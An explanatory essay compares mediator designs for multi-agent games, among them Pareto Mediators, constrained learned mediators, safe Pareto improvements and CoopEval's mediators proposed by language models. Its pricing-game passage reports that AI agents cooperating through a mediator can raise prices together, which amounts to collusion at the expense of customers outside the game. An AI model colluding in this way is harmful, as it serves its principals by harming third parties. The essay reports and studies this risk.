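Suppose two restaurants, X and Y, each have one free seat. Ann and Ben have both booked Y, which is worth 1 to each, and both delegate to the mediator. Cat has booked X and does not delegate. The seat at X is worth 2 to Cat, 1.2 to Ann and nothing to Ben. If two people book the same seat, a fair lottery decides who gets it, so each expects half its value.

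Ann and Ben each have a floor of 0.5. The Pareto Mediator's general rule moves Ann to X:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann (delegates)** | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| **Ben (delegates)** | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| **Cat (stays out)** | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| **Total** | 3.0 | 2.6 |

The delegating pair's total rises from 1.0 to 1.6, but Cat loses half her payoff and the overall total falls. Cat could protect herself by delegating, since she would then be guaranteed at least 2 and the mediator couldn't send anyone else to X. So she has a reason to delegate even if the mediator can't offer her anything better.

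Ann might have done the same without a mediator, because switching to X alone also raises her payoff from 0.5 to 0.6. But a mediator can also do harm that no individual would do alone, by changing several moves together. For example, in one game from CoopEval, a comparison of cooperation mechanisms by Tewolde and colleagues, two sellers each choose a price from $2 to $5. If they choose the same price, each earns that amount. Otherwise, the cheaper seller earns the lower price plus $2, and the other earns the lower price minus $2. Undercutting drives both prices down to $2, and a seller who then raises the price alone earns nothing. But if both submit "$2" and delegate, a Pareto Mediator can raise both prices to $5, so that each seller earns $5 instead of $2.

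This counts as full cooperation in the game, but real customers, who aren't players, would pay more. Tewolde and colleagues warn in their impact statement that agents that cooperate while disregarding everyone else may be colluding, which can lower overall welfare.

The restaurant mediator that McAleer and colleagues tested would have left Cat's seat alone. It set aside places for the diners who hadn't delegated and assigned the others only to the places left. In their matching game, the mediator paired up only delegating agents who had no partner. The general rule has no such safeguard, though one could easily be added by giving outsiders a payoff floor as well. In the example, everyone would then stay where they were. But the mediator would need to know the outsiders' payoffs, which it currently doesn't.

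### Giving players a reason to join

Ivanov and colleagues want players to be free to refuse the mediator but to have no reason to do so. They criticize researchers who treat any increase in total reward as cooperation, even if some agents would do better by breaking away. In their view, self-interested agents cooperate only if none of them could gain by acting differently.

A mediator that only maximizes its clients' total payoff can lose both the players it sacrifices and those who would rather benefit without contributing. The two conditions that Ivanov and colleagues set for a mediator address these problems in turn. They express them as constraints. Let Vᵢ(G) be player i's expected payoff when the group G delegates:

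- **Incentive compatibility:** for a player i who delegates, the average of Vᵢ(G) must be at least the average of Vᵢ(G without i).
- **Encouragement:** for a player j who stays out, the average of Vⱼ(G with j) must be at least the average of Vⱼ(G).

The averages are over the groups that might form, because players decide before they know who else will delegate.

The mediator learns by trial and error, like the players. Its reward is the delegating players' total payoff, with extra weight on the payoff of each player it acts for and a negative weight on the payoff of each outsider. The weights grow when the mediator violates the constraints and shrink when it meets them with room to spare. Because of the negative weight, the mediator benefits when outsiders do worse. Ivanov and colleagues say this isn't punishment, because the delegating players just cooperate less often when someone doesn't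 delegate.

Their three-player game, with a fund that doubles contributions, shows the effect. A player who joins the other two in delegating gets 1, but one who stays out gets 4/3 if the mediator always contributes for those two. If it contributes for each of them only three quarters of the time, the outsider's average falls to 1, the same as for joining, and the average for the two who delegate falls from 1/3 to 1/4. The trained mediator contributed 77% of the time, close to three quarters.

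The Pareto Mediator's floor is stricter in that it applies to every outcome rather than to the average. Ivanov and colleagues' mediator decides separately for each player, so when two delegate, each will sometimes contribute alone and lose 1/3. At the ideal rate, this happens to a given player about 19% of the time. The Pareto Mediator would rule out this loss if everyone had submitted "keep", because its floor would then be 0.

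But incentive compatibility also covers, on average, a case that the floor misses in larger groups, where a player could do better by leaving while the others stay. Neither approach protects outsiders. The encouragement constraint limits how well outsiders can do, and it would allow the mediator to take half of Cat's payoff because she could do better by joining. Ivanov and colleagues don't cite the Pareto Mediator or make this comparison.

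### How often should players be able to leave?

McAleer and colleagues suggest that letting players delegate partway through a game could give them more autonomy. Ivanov and colleagues' mediator already allows this by letting each player choose again whether to delegate after every commitment window of k steps.

They tested the effect in a two-round game where mutual defection always gives both players 0. Mutual cooperation gives the first player -1 and the second player 4 in round one, then gives each player 2 in round two. A mediator that maximizes the players' total payoff cooperates for both of them in both rounds. When the players could choose again each round, the first player delegated only about 1% of the time in round one, but did delegate in round two. When one decision covered both rounds, the first player delegated 99% of the time, since its combined payoff of 1 is better than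 0.

The longer commitment raises the total payoff over both rounds from 4 to 7, but all of the gain goes to the second player. The first player's payoff falls from 2 to 1, because that player can no longer skip the bad round and join for the good one. Delegating is voluntary in both versions, so players' freedom depends on more than whether they may refuse.

In the ten-round fund game, even the mediator with both constraints did better when players had fewer chances to leave. When players chose every round whether to delegate, they delegated 80% of the time and earned a reward of 0.48, on a scale from 0 to 1. When they chose once for the whole game, they delegated more than 99% of the time and earned 0.99.

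### Improving on what players would have done anyway

The Pareto Mediator sets floors from the submitted actions, which players choose knowing that the mediator will use them. Research on safe Pareto improvements instead starts from how the players would have behaved without any agreement. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, introduced the idea with a story about two countries that both want the same desert. Each appoints a representative to decide what to do. By default both countries raise armies, since a country without one is open to invasion, and the representatives then choose whether to demand the desert:

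| | Demand | Refrain |
|---|---|---|
| **Demand** | -5, -5 | 2, 0 |
| **Refrain** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

If both representatives demand the desert, the countries go to war. The countries don't know what their representatives will choose. Each country might expect the other side to back down, so they may not be able to agree on a fixed division of the desert.

The two countries can still agree to change their representatives' instructions. Under the new instructions, both representatives must act without an army but treat a clash of demands as if it were still worth -5. They see the same payoffs as before, so they should make the same choices. Without armies, a clash is really worth 1 to each country. If the representatives would have started a war, both countries are now 6 points better off. Otherwise, nothing changes. Each country's instruction depends on the other giving a matching one, because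 a country that disarmed alone would be open to invasion.

A Pareto Mediator could also prevent the war. If both countries submit "demand" with an army and delegate, each is guaranteed at least -5, and the mediator can give each of them 1. But as in the earlier game of Chicken, removing the danger of a clash also removes the reason to back down. Oesterheld and Conitzer keep the danger in the representatives' instructions, so the representatives still have a reason to back down.

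*Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) includes a scheme closer to the Pareto Mediator, in which all players reveal how they would have played and commit to replacing the result with a better one. This can help whenever the players might otherwise reach an outcome that leaves room for a Pareto improvement. But they have to reveal their intentions credibly, which Sauerberg and Oesterheld call "a strong assumption". It might hold for a player who everyone knows will copy a certain public figure.

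The Pareto Mediator accepts whatever action a player submits and doesn't ask anyone to report preferences truthfully. McAleer and colleagues see this as an advantage. They argue that it lets their approach avoid several famous theorems, which show that no voting system can meet certain reasonable requirements. But a player who submits "demand" may be bargaining, and might not have chosen it without a mediator. The floor then guarantees an improvement on an outcome that might never have happened.

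McAleer and colleagues also suggest extending their mediator to games where players can pay each other. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) added such payments to safe Pareto improvements. They generated 50,000 random two-player games of each size from three to nine actions per player, and found that payments made safe improvements much more common and increased the gains. Payments also tended to make it harder for the players to agree on which improvement to choose, since they could now bargain over how to divide the gains.

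### Mediators designed by language models

In CoopEval, published at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, Tewolde and colleagues tested mediators with language models for the first time. Their related-work appendix lists the Pareto Mediator paper and one by Ivanov and colleagues as earlier work on mediation with learning agents, but doesn't discuss the Pareto Mediator's rule.

Tewolde and colleagues used six models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. Newer models have since surpassed all of these. The researchers told each model to maximize its own points. The models played the prisoner's dilemma, the pricing game described above, a trust game about sharing the returns on an investment, and a three-player contribution game.

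For mediation, each model proposed a mediator by specifying the actions the mediator would take for each possible number of delegating players. The models then voted for every proposal they approved of and played the game with the winning mediator, whose full plan they could read before deciding whether to delegate. These mediators differ from Pareto Mediators because their actions depend on how many players delegate. Players don't submit an action when they delegate, so there is nothing from which to calculate a floor.

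The results are on a scale where 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column shows what happened after simulated selection, in which models that earned more became more common:

| | Average | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| **No mechanism** | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| **Repeated play** | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| **Mediation** | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| **Contracts** | 0.80 | 1.00 |

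Under the contracts, players agreed to pay each other depending on what each player did. Mediation did slightly worse at first, mainly because GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to delegate to the mediator that had won the vote. GPT-4o sometimes identified delegating as the best option but chose at random anyway, to "stay unpredictable". It scored 0.24 under mediation, compared with 0.87 for Gemini with reasoning. Selection raised the average by making models like GPT-4o rare.

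The models also had more influence over the mediator than the players in McAleer and colleagues' 2021 experiments, who could only accept or refuse a rule that someone else had written. The models could propose a rule and vote on it, and a model that lost the vote could still refuse to delegate.

### Does reading the plan make punishment safer?

The 2021 case against the Punishing Mediator depended on players having to learn by trial and error. A language model that can read the mediator's plan can work out in advance that everyone will do well if they all join. CoopEval's results suggest that such reasoning can get players most of the way to cooperation without a long period of damaging mistakes, which weakens the objection to mediators that withhold cooperation until everyone joins.

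But it doesn't justify severe punishment. In all four CoopEval games, the mediator can respond to a holdout by playing the ordinary selfish action, which lowers the delegating players' payoffs little or not at all. To punish a holdout in the restaurant game, it would have to send diners to places where they might not get a table. Tewolde and colleagues tested no game where punishment hurt the delegating players that much, and they didn't compare their mediators with a Pareto Mediator.

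Their games also had only two or three players. If each of ten players delegates 95% of the time, independently of the others, at least one will stay out in about 40% of rounds. Punishment would then fairly often lower the payoffs of even those players who understand the plan perfectly. A Pareto Mediator could still improve outcomes for the players who delegate, but in a contribution game this would also give players a reason to stay out.

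### Mediating the choice of agent

Madmon and Tennenholtz (2025), in *Position*, argue that mediators should also influence which AI agents people deploy. They treat the design of an agent as a move in a game, since the best design depends on which agents others use. In their example, two parties choose agents to negotiate a contract. Each can use an expensive model or a cheap one, and the second party can also add a tool that looks up market prices. When both act in their own interest, they choose the cheap model and the second party adds the tool, which gives each party a payoff of 3.90.

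Madmon and Tennenholtz show that a platform could raise the two parties' total payoff from 7.80 to 8.47 by banning the tool. But the payoffs would then be 4.62 and 3.85, so the second party would lose slightly, and neither party could opt out of the ban. Madmon and Tennenholtz acknowledge the general objection that mediation may be unfair to people who did better without it. One of their answers is to require a Pareto improvement, which would rule out this ban.

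A Pareto Mediator would meet that requirement. If both parties submitted their usual choices and delegated, it would give both expensive models and leave out the tool, and their payoffs would be 3.91 and 4.23. The total of 8.14 is lower than under the ban, but neither party loses. The company that sells the tool could still lose business, as Madmon and Tennenholtz recognize when they discuss effects on outsiders. They suggest including such companies as players in the game, so that the mediator has to consider their interests.
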